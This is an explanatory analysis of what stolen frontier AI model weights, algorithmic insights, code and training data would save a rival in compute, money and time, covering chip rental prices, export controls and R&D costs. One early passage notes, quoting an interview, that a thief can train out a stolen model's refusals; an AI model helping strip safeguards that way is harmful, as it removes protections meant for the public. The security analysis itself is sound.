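# What stolen AI models and research are worth to a rival: estimating the compute, money and time saved

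## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what does it mean to value it?

A competitor or a foreign government might want to copy the trained models, methods, software and data of companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A thief who obtains any of these skips some of the work that went into it. Valuing the theft means estimating how much work and time the thief saves, and whether the thief could have done the work alone.

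### Training, weights and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, splits text into tokens (pieces of words; three English words make roughly four tokens) and generates more text by predicting the next token. It computes each prediction using multiplication and addition. The learned numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, or parameters.

The weights start out random, and training sets them. The developer's computers run the model on a passage, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. Later stages also adjust the weights, but use graded answers and practice tasks instead of raw text. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer has a file of numbers.

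Running the finished model is inference, which leaves the weights as they are. Whoever holds the file and suitable chips can do it.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, with Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, as the standard. Chip-hours track cost more closely than FLOP do, because cloud companies rent chips out by the hour. The number of FLOP a chip performs in an hour depends on how busy the software keeps it.

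Most of the money is spent before the weights file exists. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a thousand tokens of inference. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are old, but they show how little each use of a model costs compared with training it.

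The worked calculations use an invented model, called the *example model*. It took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, its weights fill a 2-terabyte file, and it uses 400 billion parameters for each token (many large models send each token through only part of their weights). Results based on these numbers are illustrations and need not match any real model. For example, copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

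### What a thief can take

Stolen **weights** give the thief a working model straight away. The thief still needs computing power for inference, some machine-learning skill, and knowledge of the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation that the weights plug into. RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. He also pointed out that the owner can no longer monitor use and that the thief can train out the model's refusals.

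**Algorithmic insights.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more cheaply. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and an employee can give it away in conversation. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to turn an insight into a model, but can then use it in one model after another.

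**Code** is the software that trains models and serves them to users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count practical implementations as insights, so the two categories overlap. The distinction still seems useful, because getting tens of thousands of lines of tested software saves a rival different work than hearing about an idea does.

**Training data.** RAND observes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so much of it is outside their exclusive control. A rival that steals this data mainly saves the labour of collecting, cleaning and selecting it. If the developer commissioned or generated the data for itself, the rival also gains data it cannot find elsewhere.

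The same technique can exist in code, in an internal document and in someone's head, and a set of weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce it. So a single theft may deliver parts of several assets, and adding up a separate price for each would overstate the value of what was stolen.

### Two futures

Theft value is what a successful theft gives the thief beyond what it would have had anyway. It is a difference:

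theft value = (the thief's position with the stolen asset) − (the thief's position at the same date without it)

The value depends heavily on the second term. Suppose a rival steals the example model four months before it would have finished an equally good one of its own. After those four months, the theft no longer gives it a better model than it would have had, but it keeps whatever it gained from the head start and any money and chips it saved by cancelling its own project. If the rival could have downloaded an equally good model for free on the day of the theft, the value of the weights is close to zero, however much the owner spent on them.

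The owner's loss is a separate quantity from the thief's gain. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the example model and uses it only internally, to sort intercepted documents. The owner loses no customers and may only have to pay for an investigation and better security. The service gains a tool that it perhaps could not have built for years.

Published estimates of the cost of espionage tend to measure the victim's loss. One example is the FBI's estimate, cited in The Cipher Brief's column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. According to the same column, the US Justice Department accused the telecoms company Huawei in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. That allegation concerns the thief's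 gain, which can't be calculated from the victim's lost sales.

### Money, months and capabilities

There are three ways to measure the gain, and Nevo touched on all of them in the interview. The first is the money and compute avoided. He said a thief who gets the weights bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. The second is lead time, the number of months by which one developer reaches a given level of capability before another. Nevo thought stolen models might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The third is capabilities gained, the things a thief can do with the model and could not do before. Nevo's greatest worry was that someone would use a stolen model "to do something terrible".

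Savings in compute, money and time can't always be combined into a single dollar figure. Suppose two rivals steal the example model. The first has already reserved the chips for a training run of the same size. Theft frees those chips, so the rival avoids the full 5×10^26 FLOP, but the time it gains may be no more than the months the run would have lasted. The second can't get enough chips because of export controls. Theft gives it a capability but saves it no money, since it was never going to pay for the run. Its gain could still be valued at replacement cost, meaning what it would have to spend to produce an equivalent asset itself, at a stated date and at the prices it faces. But if nobody will sell it the chips, there may be no price to use.

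Money does not convert into time at a fixed rate. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so doubling the budget does not halve the schedule. The value of a month's lead also depends on what the rival does with it. For example, newer models soon surpass a stolen one, which Nevo granted matters for competition between countries. He said it hardly matters for misuse, because a model capable of something terrible is still capable of it after its owner releases a better one.

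Adding the value of the time saved to the replacement cost can also count the same benefit twice. This happens if the replacement cost already includes a premium for having the asset immediately.

### Who needs the number

Security is expensive, and how much is worthwhile depends on who would try to attack. RAND sorted attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. The budget for each level is an upper limit for a single operation.

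| Level | People and time | Budget | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
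| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A defender can crudely test which of these attackers would find the theft worth its cost by multiplying the theft value by the operation's chance of success. The operation breaks even if the result covers what it costs. If we use the old figure of $78 million for GPT-4 as the value, an OC4 operation that spends its full $10 million breaks even with a 13 per cent chance of success. For an OC5 operation that spends its full $1 billion to break even, the theft would have to be worth about thirteen times as much, even if success were certain.

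The test probably makes the top level look too safe. RAND points out that states build up tools and access over many years and reuse them, so one more operation costs much less than starting from nothing. A government may also care more about gaining months of lead than about saving the cost of training. But few governments could pay for OC5 operations at the maximum budget. According to figures RAND collected, North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is less than the maximum for one such operation.

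Defences against the top two levels change how a company works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2, if it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. That judgement relies on some idea of what each asset is worth to an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of particular thefts, and refer instead to forecasting studies that have tried, such as the AI 2027 project's security forecast.

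Legislators also need estimates of what stolen models and research are worth, and they have recently been asking for the facts behind them. On 30 April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters from Senators Grassley and Banks to nine AI companies. The senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats.

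Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's story for Reuters, reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that the theft of one advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead over China. That is an estimate of lead time erased, in this case all of it, but Alper's story gives no calculation behind it. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and no reply to Khanna appears to be public.

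### The public record

Very few thefts of a leading model's weights are known. RAND counted one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases were a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked onto the open internet, where every rival could download them at once, so we can learn little from these cases about what a single thief would gain from a secret copy.

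Alper likewise wrote that few cases of weight theft are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have many times reported distillation, in which another company trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to capabilities "extracted" from American ones, but distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights.

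A more recent break-in was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers reached the firm's development machines in October 2026 through an outside cloud provider. They got access to billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Greig does not mention stolen weights, and Fireworks does not build frontier models, but the case shows that criminals can reach an AI company's research machines through a supplier.

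So short a list is probably not very reassuring. According to RAND, the most capable intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone could already have stolen frontier weights in secret. But because no such theft has been documented, outsiders can't look up what a thief saved and have to estimate it from the work a thief would skip.

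## What would it cost the rival to repeat the final training run?

A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to repeat the final training run, the training that produced the released model. Outsiders can estimate the cost of repeating it from the model's training compute, the speed of the chips and the price of using them.

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

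Peak chip speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do in an hour. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4×10^14 per second, or 1.44×10^18 per hour. The example model's 5×10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 350 million chip-hours. That would cost $0.7 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.05 billion at prices from $1.50 to $3.00. These figures, like all those based on the example model, are illustrative.

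The price range comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. Denain and Wu used the same formula to estimate what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, paid for their training runs. But they assumed utilisation of only 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training, partly because they assumed the developers used H800 chips. These match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and slower connections to other chips. At that utilisation, the example model needs 400 to 930 million chip-hours, which cost $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

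The total also depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and its answers are graded. Chips spend much of this stage generating text, which uses less of their capacity. Denain and Wu give utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If a tenth of the example model's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation and the rest ran at 40 per cent, the total would rise to about 450 million chip-hours, with nearly a third of them spent on reinforcement learning. Training with less precise numbers lowers the total because chips can do the arithmetic faster. For one model trained this way, Denain and Wu used a peak speed of about 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second, which would cut the original 350 million chip-hours by about a third.

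### Renting chips or owning them

The formula above prices the run as if the rival rented every chip. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compared this with the cost to a developer that owns its chips. An owner still has the hardware when training ends, so they charged the run only for the value the hardware lost while it was training, plus electricity:

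hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term converts chip-hours to chip-years. The 0.32 is the annual rate at which the hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues took it from the historical improvement in chips' performance per dollar. At that rate, a chip is worth about 72 per cent of its price after one year.

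The example model needs about 40,000 chip-years. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000 when training starts, the hardware loses about $0.5 billion in value during the run. In Cottier and colleagues' average breakdown, chips, servers and networking make up 90 per cent of this kind of cost and electricity about 10 per cent. Adding electricity would bring the total to just under $0.6 billion.

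On average, Cottier and colleagues' rental estimates were about twice as high as their ownership estimates. A cloud company's rental price has to cover its buildings, staff, idle chips and profit as well as the hardware's loss of value. They also expected public rental prices to be higher than what leading developers pay, since most own their chips or have private deals.

Google is an extreme case because it designs its own AI chips, which Cottier and colleagues valued at their estimated production cost. They put Gemini Ultra's final run at $30 million, far below the nearly $200 million that RAND cited. A rival can't buy Google's chips at that cost, so the lower figure is little help in estimating what anyone else would pay to reproduce the model.

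Rent is usually the better guide to what a theft is worth, even when the rival owns its chips. Chips lose value as newer ones come out, whether or not anyone uses them, so skipping a training run saves little more than the electricity if the chips would otherwise sit idle. With chips scarce in 2026, though, the rival is probably much more likely to have other work for them. Skipping the run then frees the chips for that work, and the market rent roughly measures what that is worth.

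A rival also needs cash to buy chips before it can start, and neither method estimates how much. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their $40 million estimate for the run itself. Finishing the example run in just under five months would take 100,000 chips, which cost $4 billion at $40,000 each. Theft saves the rival less than the full $4 billion, because it would have kept the chips and used them again. But a rival that can't raise $4 billion can't do the run, even if the cost per chip-hour is low.

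### How well do outsiders know the compute?

The cost is proportional to the FLOP, so any error in the compute estimate produces the same percentage error in the cost. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, as the largest known training run, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as the example model. It gives no error range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million, at the bottom of the range calculated above. This is only a weak check, since both numbers come from Epoch AI.

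Cost estimates can be far off when a developer discloses little. Denain and Wu estimated that MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million, or roughly a factor of three in each direction. If outsiders were as uncertain about the example model's compute, a central estimate of $0.7 billion would have a range of about $0.2 billion to $2 billion.

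It isn't always clear what belongs in the total, either. Developers sometimes use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that trained the larger one. An estimate of a thief's savings should probably include it, unless the rival already has a comparable source of data, because repeating the smaller model's run also requires the data that the larger model generated.

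### The same model at a later date

An estimate of replacement cost needs a date because both the price of a chip-hour and the number of chip-hours required change over time. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, according to the report, most observers had expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the higher prices to demand for running models, especially AI agents that work through many steps, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive.

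Rents had risen further by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two prices for mid-October, one based on completed rentals and one on advertisements. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the new list price of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. The last column multiplies each price by the example model's 350 million chip-hours.

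| Date | Kind of H100 price | Price per chip-hour | Example run (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $0.60 billion |
| March 2026 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $0.82 billion |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $0.96 billion |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $1.24 billion |
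| From 1 October 2026 | Nebius list price (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $1.58 billion |

These prices measure different things, so the table as a whole doesn't show a trend. The two one-year contracts are comparable with each other, and the price rise between them alone increases the cost of the run by almost 40 per cent in five months. The $2 an hour used in the first calculation was already low by October 2026.

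Switching to newer chips would not have avoided the increase. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January 2026, while rents had risen 160 per cent for the newer H200 and 120 per cent for the B200. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took these figures from the price tracker Ornn.

These prices are also for modest quantities. SemiAnalysis wrote that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find in early 2026, and that half the suppliers it asked had sold out. Developers get very large clusters through four- or five-year contracts. A rival that wanted 100,000 chips for five months would probably have to commit to several years of rent, or outbid the companies already using them.

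But the number of chip-hours needed to reach a given capability has been falling as developers find better training methods. A rival that starts a year later can therefore train an equally good model with less compute than the original run used. Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute requirement is falling.

*GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling the economic effects of AI automation, collects several older estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that it halved every 16 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) gave an uncertain estimate of about nine months. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that it halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold saving each year.

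*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and, in one exercise, directly compares how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same level. The annual reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because it rests on few data points. Small gaps in time can also produce absurd rates. For example, if a model needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the annual reduction would be 5^12-fold, or more than 200 million-fold.

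The table below shows the example model one year later, with the price held at $2 per chip-hour. The sixfold figure is an assumption between the threefold estimate and the tenfold median.

| Annual saving in compute | Compute needed after one year | Chip-hours | Cost (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5×10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $0.70 billion |
| Threefold | 1.7×10^26 FLOP | 117 million | $0.23 billion |
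| Sixfold | 8.3×10^25 FLOP | 58 million | $0.12 billion |
| Tenfold | 5×10^25 FLOP | 35 million | $0.07 billion |

Even the slowest of these rates outweighs the rise in rents. At the October price of $2.74, a threefold saving still lowers the cost of the run to $0.32 billion. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the original run and still differ by a factor of three on the cost of repeating it a year later.

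The cost of matching a model can also fall suddenly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because new techniques for improving a model after its main training had changed which training was worth paying for. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of main training and $2 million of later training match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. A rival that steals a model just before such a drop avoids an expensive run, but it could soon have done a cheaper one instead if it had learned the new techniques.

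A rival gets the savings behind each rate in the table only if it knows the methods that produced them. Some methods appear in public papers, but a leading developer may keep others secret for months or years. An average rate based on the best models of each date may therefore be too high for a rival that is cut off from the leaders' research.

The price of using models can fall without training getting cheaper, so it can be a misleading guide to the cost of repeating a training run. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Developers can lower this cost by making models smaller and serving them more efficiently. A thief that steals a large model still has to pay to run that model, so it does not automatically benefit from these price cuts.

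The cost of reaching a given capability falls over time, but the newest models keep getting more expensive to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The final run behind a stolen model therefore quickly becomes less expensive to repeat, but a thief that waits a year and steals the next leading model probably saves more money.

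### A buyer under export controls

The cost estimated so far applies to a rival that can buy computing power at market prices. But US export controls bar sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence, so Chinese buyers in 2026 have had to rely on smuggled hardware, older or weaker chips, and chips rented abroad.

Smuggled servers are expensive. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, for a server built around the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) gives a premium of 2.5 to 4 times, because it compares a similar Chinese price with higher American listings. This article is weak evidence because it is a republished commentary on other outlets'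 reporting. In the figures it relays, the price of an eight-chip server rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026, more than 8 million in June, and around 22 million by the start of December.

James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that even servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000.

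Suppose the rival has to buy all its hardware for the example run at five times the American price. The hardware's loss of value during the run rises from $0.5 billion to about $2.6 billion, and the up-front bill for 100,000 chips rises from $4 billion to $20 billion. These figures are again illustrative, and they assume the premium would stay the same for an order this large, which is unlikely.

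It isn't clear whether anyone regularly pays such prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* notes that reporters could not verify the listings and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers.

Two H100 rental prices from inside China are below the $2.74 per chip-hour that EconoTimes reported for completed rentals. *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*, from the Chinese price-reporting service Shanghai Metals Market, gives a top rate of 14.76 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2.05 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 average that Denain and Wu use. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a Beijing buyer offered 88,000 yuan a month per eight-chip server in October, or about $2.12 per chip-hour.

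Quotes for small lots show that some Chinese companies can rent a few H100s at an ordinary price. If 100,000 connected chips rented at the same rate, export controls would add nothing to the price of the example run, but we can't infer the price of a system that large from these quotes. The Beijing buyer wanted only 16 to 32 servers, or at most 256 chips, which would take about 156 years to complete the run. The B300 listings might reflect the scarcity of large, modern systems, or they might be asking prices that few buyers pay. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

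Renting chips abroad used to be the way around this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company could therefore train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any.

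In November 2026, Nvidia and the US government both moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips overseas. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota under which Nvidia's partners abroad must keep 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, then issued a rule on remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that from 19 November, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

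The limit is low compared with what a training run needs. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that the limit equals about 750 H100s at full power. The example run would take 53 years on 750 chips. A rival could try to rent just under the limit from each of some 130 separate data centres, for almost 100,000 chips in total. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so the sites would need very fast connections, and the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work.

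Smugglers still bring modern hardware into China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company installed a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that US officials believe the whole trade is worth billions of dollars. At $3 million for eight chips, however, a billion dollars buys only about 2,700, compared with about 14,000 at the late-2025 price. Hindustan Times quotes a trader who expected supplies to run out within two or three months.

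### When the price is time

A rival that can't buy more chips can still do the run on the chips it has, more slowly but perhaps at a normal cost per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs $0.7 billion with either 100,000 or 10,000 H100s, but with 10,000 it takes four years instead of five months.

No sensible developer would spend four years on that run, because better methods would overtake it. The rival could use its chips for something else at first, and start later with a more efficient method. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year, the rival learns each improvement as it appears, and its stock of chips does not grow. If the run would take *T* years when started today, then waiting *w* years first gives

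total time = *w* + *T* ÷ 3^*w*

Waiting helps as long as the required compute shrinks faster than the rival could work through it. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the rival finishes soonest by starting when the run would take about 11 months, or about seven months if it falls sixfold. The table gives the shortest time from today to a finished model of the same capability.

| H100s available | Start today | Best start, threefold saving | Best start, sixfold saving |
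|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 20,000 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10,000 | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 750 | 53 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |

These times are illustrative and cover only the run and the wait before it. The theft spares a rival with 100,000 chips a large bill and about five months of computing, and spares one with 10,000 chips roughly two years. The second rival's run costs less if it waits, because it pays for fewer chip-hours, so an estimate in money alone would make the theft look less valuable to the rival that saves more time.

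The assumptions could be wrong. A rival finishes sooner if it gets new chips during the wait, and later if it can't learn the leaders' methods. In the worst case, not learning them means it takes as long as the second column shows.

A rival might be short of chips because of limited money as well as export controls. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over twelve months, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At those rates, the $0.7 billion example run would take up about five years of MiniMax's R&D compute spending or more than three years of Z.ai's. Neither company could have done the run at that level of spending unless investors or a government paid for it.

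## Should the rest of the development cost be counted?

Before the final training run, a developer experiments at several scales, generates training data, tests which ideas are worth scaling up, and trains models it never releases. A thief who takes the finished weights pays for none of this, so the cost of the final run may understate the saving. But a rival working on its own might not have needed all of that research, and counting the full development cost can make an estimate ten times larger.

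### The final run's share of research computing

R&D compute is the computing a developer uses for research, experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024. About $0.5 billion of that, or 9.6 per cent, went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8 per cent. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

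The cost of the final runs is less certain. The largest was probably GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the middle values gives about $0.4 billion. The low values give $0.13 billion and the high values give $1.2 billion, though all three assumptions are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared each company's R&D compute over a year with the estimated cost of training the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. The last column of the table shows the example model's $0.7 billion run divided by each share, as an illustrative figure for its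 full R&D compute.

| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Example model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $7.3 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $5.7 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.1 billion |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is a little too low, because the total still includes video research. A separate Epoch AI breakdown also puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, a full year cost more than $141 million and the share is lower than 22.6 per cent.

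Z.ai's share may be too high for a different reason. The company reported what it paid others for computing, but did not separately report what it spent on its own research hardware.

All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. So the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

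The bigger flaw is applying a company-wide share to one model. OpenAI's final runs in that period included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, several reasoning models and the video generator Sora. Dividing the cost of a single run by 9.6 per cent assigns that model part of the cost of all the company's research, including work on video and future products. It also leaves out research from earlier years that the model depended on. If two models came out of the same experiments, this method assigns a higher research cost to the one with the larger final run, although neither needed more research than the other.

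The $3 billion to $7 billion range is therefore an average overhead, and we can't tell from it what the example model itself required.

### Staff and other costs

Researchers' pay is also part of the cost of development. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of Anthropic's own projections that the company's costs in 2025 came to $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

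Anthropic has since published accounts as part of its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which implies costs of about $12.65 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, fairly close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. That leaves about $5.3 billion for staff and other costs, nearly twice the earlier estimate. Part of the gap may come from accounting differences, since Epoch AI started from a measure of losses that leaves out depreciation and some other charges.

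Only some of that $5.3 billion paid for developing models. It also covers sales, marketing and administration, which a rival would not save by stealing a weights file. Epoch AI could separate staff costs for the two Chinese companies, and these came to 34 per cent of R&D compute at MiniMax and 39 per cent at Z.ai. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's figures put staff and other costs together at 71 per cent. Adding between a third and 70 per cent to the example model's range takes it to roughly $4 billion to $12 billion. The upper end is almost certainly too high, because it counts sales, marketing and administration as development costs.

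According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing, but the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At that rate, a total of $7.3 billion would pay for more than seven months of the company's R&D compute, which seems like a lot to attribute to one model when the company sells four tiers.

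### Which of these costs does a thief avoid?

The argument for counting the research is that someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the failed runs as well as the successful one. A rival starting on its own doesn't know which design, data mixture or training schedule will succeed, and has to pay to find out. If each full-scale run has a one in two chance of producing a good enough model, and the rival keeps trying until one does, it should expect to pay for two runs, or $1.4 billion for the example model, plus the cost of any smaller experiments.

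But the weights are the result of the research and contain only part of what the researchers learned. A rival that wants to build a successor to the stolen model still has to learn how to train one. Its research bill may therefore arrive later rather than disappear. (A rival that steals the know-how as well is in a different position, and that know-how has a value of its own.)

So the saving depends heavily on what the rival plans to do next. An intelligence agency that only wants to use the model avoids every experiment it would have needed to produce it. An AI company that intends to keep up with the leaders may have to run many of those experiments anyway, because it needs what it would have learned from them for its next model.

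The owner's research bill is also a poor guide to what the rival would have spent. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on the outputs of leading models, or studying how a model behaves to infer how its developer built it. Just knowing that something is possible helps them decide what to work on. In theory, a company that is catching up therefore needs fewer experiments, and a larger share of its R&D compute should go to final runs.

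The evidence for this is thin so far. MiniMax's higher share fits, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the comparison inconclusive because it covers only three companies. I would give little weight to MiniMax's share anyway, because so much of it depends on the video models.

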